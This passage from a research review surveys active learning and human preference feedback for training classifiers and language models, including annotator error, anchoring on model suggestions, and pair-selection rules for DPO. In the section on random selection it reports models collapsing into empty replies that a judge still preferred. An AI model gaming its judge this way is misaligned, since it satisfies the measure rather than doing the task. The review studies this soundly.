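On film plots, CEAL obtained about 14 correct labels per round and Incremental only three, and a higher share of CEAL's labels were correct, but Incremental trained the better classifier. On news articles, ImpOr was among the best algorithms although only 28% of its labels were correct, hardly better than guessing among four categories. Accuracy stayed near 89% throughout, so most of it probably came from the 500 correct starting labels. When ActiveLab started with 50 or 100 labels instead, its accuracy rose as it collected more.

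The results also call for caution because they are averages of only three runs, and with 28 pairs of algorithms per dataset, one or two differences would look significant by chance. The text and tables are also inconsistent in places. According to the text, every algorithm significantly beat random selection on complaints, but the p-value for entropy sampling is 0.47.

Totakura and colleagues also replaced the people with ten machine annotators for the news articles. Accuracy then mostly stayed flat or fell, and ActiveLab peaked at 88.3%, compared with more than 89% when people gave the labels. This is unsurprising because the machine annotators had learned from the same 500 texts as the classifier, so their labels added little new information. They were also conventional classifiers, such as random forests, so the result is little guide to how well modern language models would work as annotators.

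No annotator gave the dataset's answer for 89 news articles, 36 complaints and 16 film plots. If people had made mistakes independently, this would have happened for almost no news articles and fewer than two film plots. One of the articles reported a Bloomberg survey in which currency traders were pessimistic about the dollar. Nine people labelled it "business" and one "sports", but the dataset's answer was "world". "Business" was a reasonable label, so the dataset's categories may be at fault.

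Relabelling can't correct such an answer, and would only make the learner more confident in it. A better annotator wouldn't have helped either, since all ten missed it. Totakura and colleagues suggest letting people also give a second choice. Somebody who answered "business, then world" would at least have shown the learner that the article was close to the line between the two categories.

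## How can people be helped to give better answers?

Clearer category definitions might have prevented some of the mistakes that all of Totakura and colleagues' annotators made. The methods so far try to correct for people's mistakes only after they answer. Designers can also change how people reach their answers by training them, rewording the question, asking for a different kind of answer, or helping them while they decide.

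### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

When people don't answer as the choice model assumes, researchers usually look for a better model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to bring people's answers closer to the model.

They used the delivery game in which a van gains and loses points, taught everyone its rules, and asked them to compare pairs of short routes. They steered some people towards judging by partial return (the points collected during the clip) and others towards regret (how far the moves fell short of the best ones). A control group got no steering. There were three methods:

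- *Showing the figures.* Each clip appeared with its partial return, or with its regret under the name "opportunity cost". Nobody told people to use these figures. A real project couldn't do this, because calculating the figures requires the reward that the learner is trying to find.
- *Training.* People learned to calculate the "score so far" (partial return) or the "biggest possible final score", which ranks two clips in the same order as regret if they start from the same place. They practised with feedback and then made 50 comparisons without help. The question they answered also named the quantity, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the training from that of the wording.
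- *Rewording.* "Which path do you prefer?" became either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows how often people's answers matched the target model's own ranking of the two clips, first in the control group and then in the steered group:

| Method | People per group | Steered towards partial return | Steered towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
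| Showing the figures | 39 (partial return), 43 (regret), 42 (control) | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Rewording | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Showing people the figures and training them both worked for either model. Training also made people more decisive. The control group answered "can't tell" to 27 of 500 comparisons, compared with 3 in the group trained on partial return and 9 in the group trained on regret. Rewording the question had a smaller effect, and only for partial return.

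Training on regret didn't carry over to a new game, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth under different scoring rules. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because people had to learn a demanding calculation and then a second game. On a seven-point scale of how hard it was to stay focused, people trained on regret averaged 2.4, compared with 1.2 for people trained on partial return. Training also had less room to improve answers, since the control group's answers already matched regret 73% of the time.

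Better-fitting answers are useful only if they lead the learner to a better reward. The researchers repeatedly split each set of answers into equal parts, learned a reward from each part, and counted how often it led to nearly optimal driving. Showing the figures and rewording the question generally improved this count for both models. Training on regret improved it too, even in the new game, where the answers fitted no better. The researchers judged these improvements by looking at the curves and did not test them for significance.

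Training people on partial return made their answers fit the model much better, but the learned rewards were still poor. This is probably because, as described earlier, adding the same number of points to every step doesn't change the choices that partial return predicts. Comparisons in which one route ends early can fix this, but the randomly generated clips contained too few of them. When the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons of that kind, the learned rewards led to nearly optimal driving more often.

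Rewording a question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to a random exit, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider where the van ended up, even when that was due to luck. It moved their answers significantly towards the regret model, which doesn't account for luck, but did not move them significantly towards the intended model.

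These groups were small, and most of the significance tests treat each answer as a separate observation, although each person gave about 50. The researchers also excluded many people for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. In the main training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return groups, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. In the rewording experiment, they removed 33 of 60. The results therefore describe people who understood the task well, and real annotators may understand their task less well.

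### Asking for more than a label

*Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of question whose answers can give more information than the single bit of a yes-or-no label. The program learned to classify words as positive or negative. In a selection question, the annotator picks the most positive (or most negative) of several words and labels it. In a ranking question, the annotator puts all the words in order and marks where the positive ones end.

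With four words, a ranking question has 24 possible orders and five possible places for the mark, which makes 120 possible answers, or at most 6.9 bits. The last row of the table multiplies the average time per answer by the number of questions:

| | Label one word | Select from four | Rank four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 2 | 8 | 120 |
| Most information | 1 bit | 3 bits | 6.9 bits |
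| Time per answer | 4.4 seconds | 6.5 seconds | 17.3 seconds |
| Questions to reach 75% accuracy | 1,310 | 468 | 191 |
| Total time | 95 minutes | 51 minutes | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs the fewest questions, but selection takes slightly less of the annotator's time. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues therefore let the learner choose the type of question that should provide the most information per second, which reduced total time by more than 57% compared with labels alone. The response times came from real people, but the answers came from simulated annotators, which were based on scores people gave to words and did not get tired of ranking.

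The gain also depends on the learner's assumption that a person ranks words by picking the best, then the best of the rest, and so on, with each choice following a formula like Bradley–Terry. This assumption would fail for someone who ranks carelessly after the first choice.

Developers of language models already use rankings. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes how annotators for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt. A ranking of nine replies gives 36 pairs but at most 18.5 bits of information, much less than 36 separate comparisons could give, because some results follow from others. For example, if A ranks above B and B above C, A must rank above C. InstructGPT's developers trained on all the pairs from a prompt together because treating them as unrelated led to overfitting.

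Annotators can also say how sure they are. Suppose half of an annotator's answers are 95% reliable and the other half are 65% reliable, so that 80% are right overall. If the learner can't tell the two kinds apart, each answer provides 0.28 bits. If the annotator marks which are which, the average rises to 0.39 bits, a gain of 40% with one extra click. The gain disappears if people's confidence isn't related to their accuracy.

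An option such as "can't tell" prevents some guesses if people feel free to use it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) let people who were checking facts answer "Can't confidently assess", but asked them to try to avoid it and counted it as a mistake. This is reasonable when measuring accuracy, but a learner that uses abstentions to find hard questions would lose useful information.

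Some interfaces make the options easier to compare without changing the kind of answer people give. Shi describes one called DxHF, in which a language model splits two replies into separate factual claims and links the claims that match. The annotator can quickly see where the replies differ, and still picks the better one. The weakness is that the annotator relies on a model to extract the claims correctly, although the full text remains available.

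### Letting people choose the examples

In machine teaching, the person decides which examples to label. A teacher who knew exactly where a threshold lay on a line could teach it with two labeled examples, one just on each side. But Baum and Lang's experiment with digits suggests that few people are likely to teach this well.

A more realistic benefit is that people notice mistakes the model is confident about. Suppose a spam filter is 99% sure that genuine emails from a user's bank are spam. Uncertainty sampling will never select them, but the user will complain as soon as a bank statement goes missing.

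People can't easily see what a model is unsure about. In one experiment, participants taught a program that was learning from a stream of data. Combining the program's questions with examples the participants chose led to better results than using the participants' choices alone. This comparison doesn't show how much the participants' choices would add to active learning. The researchers also ran simulations in which the annotator was always right. As the mental workload increased, the results with real people fell further behind the simulated ones. Watching a stream, picking examples and answering questions under time pressure may therefore reduce the benefit.

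Shi describes another way for the system and the annotator to share the choice of what to compare. The interface groups similar robot behaviours on a circular chart and draws lines between groups that would be useful to compare. The annotator can follow these suggestions or pick any two groups, and one answer ranks all the behaviours in one group above those in the other. This saves effort if the groups are uniform, but it mislabels any good behaviour in a mostly bad group.

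### Challenging a doubtful answer

When an answer seems doubtful, a learner can ask the person who gave it to check it. Zeni and colleagues introduced this idea in 2019 as *skeptical learning*, for phone assistants that ask users where they are or what they are doing. Only the user can answer these questions, so the assistant can't ask a second annotator.

*Learning in the Wild with Incremental Skeptical Gaussian Processes* (Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2020) describes a phone that predicts its user's location from its sensors and asks the user when it is uncertain. If the answer conflicts with a confident prediction, the phone challenges it, for example with "Are you sure you weren't at home?" The user can then confirm or change the answer, and the phone accepts this second response.

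The original version used random forests, a type of classifier that can be very confident about situations unlike any it has seen. Such a program may never ask about a new place, and may keep contradicting a user who is right. Bontempelli and colleagues switched to Gaussian processes, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. When the user and the model disagree,

chance of a challenge = Φ(d / s)

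Here d is the model's score for its own prediction minus its score for the user's answer, and s is its uncertainty about the situation. The function Φ converts 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. The model predicts the label with the highest score, so d is never negative and the user faces a challenge after at least half of all disagreements, which is a lot when the model has only just started learning.

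The method assumes that users are cooperative and that most of their mistakes are lapses of attention. In a test on artificial data, the simulated user sometimes failed to correct a wrong answer but never abandoned a right one. Real people might well abandon a right answer when the machine predicts a different one with high confidence.

Skeptical learning also can't repair mistakes that are already in the training data. If a user once answered "university" while at home, the model may learn from this and go on to challenge correct answers. Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations*, let the user correct the old answer too. Their program measures suspicion by the margin

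probability of the predicted label − probability of the user's label

If the model gives "home" a probability of 90% and the user's answer, "university", 5%, the margin between them is 0.85. When the margin exceeds a set threshold, the program looks through the past examples labelled "home" for the one whose removal would most increase the probability of "university". Retraining the model without each example in turn would take too long, so the program estimates the effect from the model's gradients. It then shows the user the past example and the new one, and the user can correct either or both.

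Teso and colleagues report that correcting old answers as well as new ones led to substantially better data and models than correcting new answers alone. Showing the user the old example also gives them a reason why their answer is being challenged, which just asking "Are you sure?" does not.

A trial with real users was less encouraging. Bontempelli, Busso and colleagues (2025), in *Help the machine to help you*, followed students at the University of Trento for four weeks. An app asked them every half hour where they were. In the second and third weeks it also sent them each day's challenges together at 7 pm, to avoid interrupting them repeatedly. On most days, more than half of the challenges went unanswered. When students did answer, the results were:

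| Student's response to the challenge | Share |
|---|---|
| Accepted the app's prediction | 25% |
| Repeated the original answer | about 60% |
| Gave a third answer | about 15% |

On average, the models that challenged students were no more accurate than models that never did. The students may have made few mistakes, since the study was short and the question was easy. Bontempelli and colleagues also suggest that some students were annoyed and rejected the challenges without considering them. In addition, the accuracy measure treated the students' answers as correct, so a model would have lost points for being right when a student was wrong.

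### Showing people the model's prediction

A learner can also show its prediction before the person answers, so that the person only has to confirm or correct it. Ghai and colleagues tested this in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020) with 36 participants, who judged from census records whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. A third of the participants saw only the record, a third also saw the model's prediction, and a third saw the record, the prediction and a bar chart of the five features that had influenced it most, such as occupation and marital status.

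Each participant answered 20 questions from a model that had just started learning and 20 from one that had already learned from 200 answers. The models chose their questions by entropy.

| | Record only | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model: correct answers | 67% | 62% | 63% |
| New model: answers that agreed with it | 55% | 58% | 63% |
| Trained model: correct answers | 54% | 59% | 55% |
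| Trained model: answers that agreed with it | 48% | 56% | 60% |

People agreed with the model more often when they saw its prediction, and more often still when they also saw an explanation, but they were not consistently more accurate. Compared with the prediction alone, explanations helped participants who had done well in a practice round but made the others less accurate. Those who knew less about incomes agreed with the model more often when it was wrong. Psychologists call this anchoring, a pull towards the first answer a person sees.

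Anchoring is a particular problem in active learning because the model's predictions are least reliable on the questions it selects. When a person copies a prediction, the model trains on its own guess as if it were independent evidence.

The choice of display did not significantly affect the accuracy of the trained models, though with 12 people per group the study could have missed a modest effect. Explanations lowered people's trust in the new model and raised it in the trained one, which could help people decide when to stop labelling. Participants also rated explanations of correct predictions more highly than those of incorrect ones, so a learner might be able to use these ratings as extra evidence.

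Suggestions from language models influence people's answers much more strongly. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowd workers marked the themes in conversations about life in New York and Boston. In the New York data, 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested were also chosen by a majority of the workers who saw no suggestions. When workers saw the suggestions, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%.

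The suggestions saved no time. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on each New York text without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4, partly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. But they felt more confident with the suggestions, which is a reason not to take an annotator's stated confidence at face value.

These themes have no answer key, so the experiment can't show whether the assisted labels were worse, but it does show how they can mislead. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 when measured against labels from unassisted workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. One theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, went from 4 texts to 19. Agreement also rose. All five workers approved 38% of GPT-4's labels when the suggestions were already highlighted on the screen, compared with 8% when they worked unaided. Someone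 who used agreement to estimate reliability would conclude that the workers had improved, when they had only read the same suggestion.

### Evidence and critiques

People can be helped without being given an answer. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people fact-check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini language model. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people judged 71.3% correctly and the AI 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

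The researchers then gave people different kinds of help with the 280 sentences. Showing the AI's verdict, confidence or reasoning made people rely on the AI too much. Showing only the search results and quotations it had found worked best and raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. People could use the evidence when the AI had found the right pages, and weren't misled even when it had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

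This is the strongest evidence here that assistance can help with the questions an active learner would ask, because the researchers chose the 280 sentences based on the AI's uncertainty. But as people became more practised, the evidence they were shown stopped helping, and the forms of help that pushed them towards an answer became harmful. Models have also improved a great deal since, so people may now do better than the AI on fewer sentences.

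A model-written critique points out possible errors in a piece of work and leaves the overall judgement to the person. This could help most with long or technical answers, where people tend to miss mistakes. Jain and colleagues describe the results so far as mixed. CriticGPT, a 2024 OpenAI model that looks for bugs in computer code, outperformed people working alone, but people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT by itself. Debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, has helped only when the models had information that the judge lacked.

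*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a persuasive explanation could lead people to always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of asking them. The paper treats the design of critiques as a problem for human–computer interaction researchers, who have studied overreliance for decades. One of their remedies is to have people commit to an answer before they see any advice.

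*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial from October of that year in which four people read the same AI-written critique of a research paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers at a machine learning conference had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only one paper and four raters, the trial can't show whether the critique helped people converge on a fair rating or anchored them to the view it expressed.

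### Whose view do the answers express?

Any guidance strong enough to improve people's answers can also replace their opinions with those of the designer or the model. In the training experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught one group that the better route is always the one with the higher score so far, and another group to judge by the biggest possible final score. They then asked people how often they agreed with the rule they had been taught, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The first group averaged 4.2 and the second 6.3. The first group still followed its rule in about three quarters of its answers, so some of its members were probably answering against their own judgement.

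The researchers reply that they change only how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. Similarly, a survey that specifies income before tax may get different figures from one that just asks about income, but nobody's income changes, and the figures are easier to interpret. Preference answers need the same clarity, because a learner that assumes partial return will misread an answer based on regret. Answers given without guidance aren't neutral either, since each person chooses a rule and the learner doesn't know which.

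They also considered whether the training had simply taught people more about how the game's points worked. If so, the answers of the best-informed group should have fitted both choice models best. But in the main experiments, each group's answers fitted best with the model it had been steered towards.

This supports the claim that the training changed how people answered. It doesn't show that their preferences stayed the same, because the researchers told participants how many points everything was worth, so their own preferences weren't at stake. Testing whether preferences change would require a task in which people already care about the result, such as deciding how closely a household robot may pass them. Researchers could train a randomly chosen half of the participants, then let everyone steer the robot or choose between finished behaviours without knowing which answers produced them.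 If training changes only how people express their preferences, both halves should make similar choices and prefer the robot that learned from the trained answers. If the trained half wants the robot to behave differently than the untrained half does, the training has changed their preferences too.

The reply doesn't cover suggested answers, which tell people what to say about a particular case. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, workers who saw suggestions from Llama, another language model, moved towards Llama's labels about as much as others had moved towards GPT-4's. This suggests people follow whichever model they see, although the two models often agreed. A designer could check for this by attaching wrong suggestions to a few questions with known answers and counting how often annotators accept them.

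## Does choosing comparisons by uncertainty improve language models?

Choosing comparisons by uncertainty sometimes improves language models, but the rules that have helped most don't pick the comparisons a model is most uncertain about. In one large experiment from 2026, training on pairs of replies that probably differed a lot in quality worked much better than training on random pairs, while training on the most uncertain pairs worked worse. Another experiment that year showed no consistent advantage over random selection.

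Researchers have tried active selection since RLHF began, though the first results were mixed. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues found that, in some tasks, choosing video clips on which an ensemble disagreed worked worse than choosing clips at random. In 2024 William Muldrew and colleagues adapted active learning to direct preference optimisation, a simpler way to train a language model on comparisons.

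With a language model, a learner can choose the prompt, the two replies to compare, and the annotator who compares them.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, making preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely. It has no separate reward model, but it gives each reply an implicit reward:

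implicit reward = λ × ln(probability under the current model / probability under the starting model)

The Bradley–Terry formula then turns the difference between two replies' implicit rewards into a predicted probability that people prefer one to the other. Suppose the constant λ (lambda) is 0.1, and training has made one reply 1,000 times as likely as before and another a tenth as likely. Their implicit rewards are 0.69 and −0.23, so the formula predicts that people prefer the first reply 72% of the time.

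The more surprising an answer is, the more it changes the model. Other things being equal, an answer with a 95% chance under the formula changes the model a tenth as much as one with a 50% chance.

In online DPO, the language model keeps writing new replies as it trains, and an annotator compares some of them. A method can estimate uncertainty with an ensemble of reward models, as in Christiano and colleagues' work, or from the language model's own probabilities, as Muldrew's does. Muldrew's method samples several replies to each prompt and estimates the entropy of the model's replies by averaging their negative log probabilities. It keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, then uses implicit rewards to choose pairs of replies.

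Entropy only loosely indicates how uncertain a model is about people's preferences. A model's responses to a request for a bedtime story have high entropy because there are many ways to write one, even if the model can already tell which stories people like. Total entropy also grows with every word, so prompts with long answers tend to score higher.

Later papers describe the second step differently. *CoAct* (2026) describes it as picking pairs whose order the model is least certain about. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that picks pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The model is confident about the order of these pairs, so labeling them is useful mainly when its prediction is wrong.

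### Large gaps in quality

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of choosing which two replies to label. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 language models wrote a reply. The models ranged from half a billion to 671 billion parameters, so the quality of the replies varied widely. An ensemble of 20 small networks, attached to an existing reward model, predicted a range for each reply's reward. The program chose one pair per prompt, another language model judged it, and the ensemble trained on the new labels after every 64 prompts.

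Suppose the ensemble gives four replies these rewards:

| Reply | Predicted reward | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.8 to 3.2 |
| B | 2.8 | 2.6 to 3.0 |
| C | 1.0 | −0.5 to 2.5 |
| D | −2.0 | −2.5 to −1.5 |

*InfoMax* picks the pair whose predicted choice is most uncertain. Here that pair is B and C, since B's chance of winning could be anywhere from 52% to 97%.

*Double Thompson sampling* comes from research on finding the best option quickly. It draws a random reward from each reply's range and picks the reply with the highest draw, then repeats this until it has picked two different replies. Here it picks A and B.

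*DeltaUCB*, one of the paper's two new rules, picks the pair in which one reply has the highest plausible chance of beating the other. Here it picks A and D, where that chance is 99.7%.

*Double reversed Thompson sampling* (DRTS), the other new rule, draws random rewards and pairs the highest with the lowest. It pairs D with either A or B.

Melikidze and colleagues used each set of labelled pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The language model started with an average score of 0.506 on four benchmarks, which covered mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general chat. The reward model started at 0.290 on a test of its own. The table shows the improvements, with the average gap between the two replies on the judge's five-point scale:

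| Choice of pair | Gap in quality | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30, as judged | 3.32 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Always the same large and small model | 1.63 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

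A language model trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB was better than one trained on 60,000 random pairs. InfoMax mostly chose replies from small, older models, whose quality was erratic. Even the preferred replies in its pairs averaged only 3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for random pairs, so the language model had poor examples to learn from. Double Thompson sampling found excellent replies but paired them with others nearly as good.

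In DPO, a comparison shows what people prefer, and its two replies also serve as examples of what to write and what to avoid. A score based on uncertainty ignores their value as examples. Comparisons with a large gap between the replies can be good training material even though people's answers to them provide little information.

The rule in the last row of the table takes this furthest by always pairing a reply from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family, and assuming that the larger model's reply is better. This rule needs no annotator or uncertainty estimate, yet it improved the language model most. It was much worse for training reward models, probably because all the replies came from the same two models. None of the nine rules picks the largest predicted gap while ignoring the ranges, so the experiment can't show how much the uncertainty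 estimates contributed to the success of DRTS and DeltaUCB.

Part of that success may also come from tuning. Melikidze and colleagues tried a grid of settings for each ensemble-based rule and kept those that did best on the benchmarks, an advantage random selection did not have. In five repeat runs, DRTS and DeltaUCB improved the language model by 0.114 and 0.101 on average, still more than twice as much as random pairs. But they improved the reward model by only 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as random pairs. The repeats may have used settings tuned for DPO.

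The advantage also shrinks with other training methods. With SimPO, random pairs improved the language model by 0.166 and DRTS pairs by 0.181, a difference no larger than the typical variation between runs. With IPO, training on InfoMax pairs cut the model's accuracy in mathematics from 76% to almost zero.

### Close comparisons

If the goal is an accurate reward model, there is a good argument for asking about close pairs. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, consider a learner that must identify the better reply in every pair in a pool. It estimates the difference in reward for each pair, with a margin of error. Once the whole range lies on one side of zero, the learner knows which reply is better, however wide the range. Zhao and Jun's simpler method therefore asks about the pair with the highest

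remaining uncertainty = margin of error − size of the estimated difference

| Pair | Estimated difference | Margin of error | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The learner selects pair 2. A rule based only on the margin of error would select pair 1, whose order is already clear. Ordinary uncertainty sampling would select pair 3, where the estimate is closest to zero but already quite precise.

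Zhao and Jun's rule could save a large number of labels. Suppose a pool has 100 unrelated pairs, 99 with a difference of one point and one with a difference of 0.1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a rule that narrows every range at about the same rate needs on the order of 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels, because it keeps collecting labels for the easy pairs until it has settled the hard one. Zhao and Jun's rule needs on the order of 100 + 1/0.1² = 200.

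They also give a more elaborate algorithm with an instance-dependent guarantee: the bound on the number of labels depends on the pairs in the pool rather than on the worst possible pool. The main term in this bound is within a constant factor of the minimum for any method, though the factor grows if some reward differences are very large. They call this the first such guarantee for the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* had already given instance-dependent bounds for a related problem, on both the number of questions and the regret, which is the reward lost while learning.

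The proofs assume that people follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and answer independently each time they see the same pair. In the example, about half of the 200 labels go to a single pair, in which people would pick the better reply only 52% of the time. Someone who saw that pair again might well repeat their first answer. Learning which reply is better also matters little, because a chatbot that sent the worse one would lose only a tenth of a point.

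Zhao and Jun tested their simpler method on real people's choices, using the AI company Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless replies. They trained only the final layer of a reward model, in batches of 50 questions. Over 50 runs, reward models trained with their rule predicted unseen choices better than those trained with random selection or four other rules. Uncertainty sampling improved slowly at first but nearly caught up. The models trained with their rule also chose better replies from sets of eight, according to two larger reward models, although some of the differences could have been due to chance. They did not use the rewards to train a language model, and they call the effect on the finished model an open question.

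Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, recommend something in between, a varied set of comparisons with moderate differences in reward. A formula in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* helps to explain why. If a reward model scores a reply by adding up weighted features of the text, an answer's information about those weights is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (difference in features)²

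where p is the chance that the annotator picks the first reply. The first factor is highest for evenly matched replies, but such replies may also have similar features, which makes the second factor small. If the difference in features grows in step with the difference in reward, the product peaks at about 2.4 points:

| Difference in reward | Chance of picking the better reply | Relative information |
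|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 |

Shen and colleagues also found that labels improved the learner more when it could compare replies to different prompts, which gives it more varied pairs to choose from.

### When random selection does as well

Oh and colleagues compared their version of Muldrew's method with random selection in online DPO. They trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using reward models or OpenAI's GPT-5 models as judges. The table shows how often each trained model's replies beat those of its starting model in the tests of harmlessness, as a percentage. The first figure in each cell is for random selection and the second for active selection, both averaged over three runs:

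| Judge | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 86.3 / 87.5 | 60.2 / 60.5 | 54.9 / 75.9 |
| DeBERTa | 73.7 / 96.5 | 97.9 / 96.7 | 78.9 / 97.4 |
| Skywork | 77.1 / 72.7 | 60.9 / 61.5 | 73.6 / 72.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.5 / 78.5 | 85.1 / 66.4 | 68.5 / 65.1 |

Active selection did better in six cells and random selection did better in the other six, including all three with GPT-5-mini. Random selection was also competitive with active selection when the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model on general instructions with GPT-5 judges.

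Active selection's three big leads coincide with collapses, in which a model learns to satisfy the judge but loses its general abilities. In one example with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, replies shrank from an average of 206 characters until all 16 sampled replies were empty after 500 training steps. The judge still preferred the trained model more than 70% of the time.

With random selection, Gemma-2B lost about 10 percentage points on general benchmarks under Beaver and 12 under DeBERTa. With active selection, its scores barely changed. Llama-3.2-3B shows the same pattern under DeBERTa, losing 11.5 points with random selection and 0.9 with active selection, although Oh and colleagues present this as a benefit for one fragile model. The results varied so much between runs that a collapse in one of three runs could account for most of each average loss.

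A possible explanation is that active selection slows training. It favours pairs with a large difference in implicit reward, and these pairs change the model little when the judge agrees with the model's prediction. Slower training would also fit the results with GPT-5-mini, where active selection won less often but preserved general abilities slightly better in all three models. If so, training for fewer steps might prevent collapses with less computation.

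Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random selection. A full cycle of writing replies, choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. The extra time matters much less when people supply the labels than when a cheap program does. If a suitable chip costs $4 an hour to rent, the extra time adds about 20 cents per batch, far less than people would charge to compare the replies.

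### Why the results differ

The pool of replies probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. Oh and colleagues' replies all came from the model in training, so the better and worse ones were probably much alike. Melikidze and colleagues used 30 models of very different ability. DRTS is meant to choose pairs with a large gap in quality, so it can't help much when the pool has no such pairs. The improvement from DRTS fell from 0.112 with all 30 models to 0.017 with only the 15 largest, but it was 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest.

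The two experiments also measured gaps differently. Melikidze and colleagues used a separate reward model to predict which replies were better. Oh and colleagues used the implicit reward, which reflects how far training has already pushed two replies apart and may be a poor guide to their quality. Oh and colleagues tested only this rule, so their results don't rule out gains from other rules. The results also don't show what would happen with models of 70 billion parameters or more.

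With IPO and SimPO, random pairs did nearly as well as pairs chosen by DRTS, but only on large datasets. A project that can collect 60,000 labels therefore has less to gain from choosing which pairs to label than one that can collect 5,000.

Some large savings are measured against a weak baseline. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) matched the results of offline RLHF on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. Offline RLHF uses a fixed set of comparisons, whereas the new method updates the language model as labels arrive, adds a small positive nudge to each training signal, and uses reward uncertainty to guide exploration. The tenfold saving combines all of these changes, so it doesn't show how much came from choosing better questions. The researchers also expect a thousandfold saving at a million labels, based on extrapolation.

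### Choosing the annotator too

Freedman and colleagues point out that standard RLHF systems don't let the learner choose who answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the comparison and the annotator together. Each annotator has a separate rationality parameter β for each type of prompt, so a person can be reliable about economics but not about music.

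Their method uses D-optimal design, a classical statistical approach that makes the overall uncertainty about the reward model's weights as small as possible. For a single question, this means choosing the comparison and annotator with the highest value of

β² × p(1 − p) × variance of the estimated difference in reward

Here p is the chance that this annotator picks the first reply. The table gives the scores for three annotators when the variance is 1:

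| Estimated difference in reward | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 3 points | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.010 |

The most reliable annotator is the best choice for the close comparison but the worst for the wide one, because that person's answer to the wide one is almost certain in advance. Barnett and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they chose only the annotator.

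Liu and colleagues proved that, given enough labels, choosing both together gives more accurate rewards than choosing only one or neither. The shortfall of the resulting language model shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many labels. The proofs assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and that the learner knows every β. In practice, the learner has to estimate each β from earlier answers, which takes more data when every annotator has several βs. Liu and colleagues did this with PRISM, which records who gave each rating, and report better rewards and better choices among replies than existing methods produced.

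Gruber and colleagues suggest that a learner should decide which person or language model to ask each question. If opinions differ, it might deliberately ask someone from a minority group.

### Human answers and machine answers

Liu and colleagues, and Zhao and Jun, used datasets of human judgements to improve reward models, not to train a language model. The two experiments that trained language models with DPO and compared selection rules both took their labels from other models.

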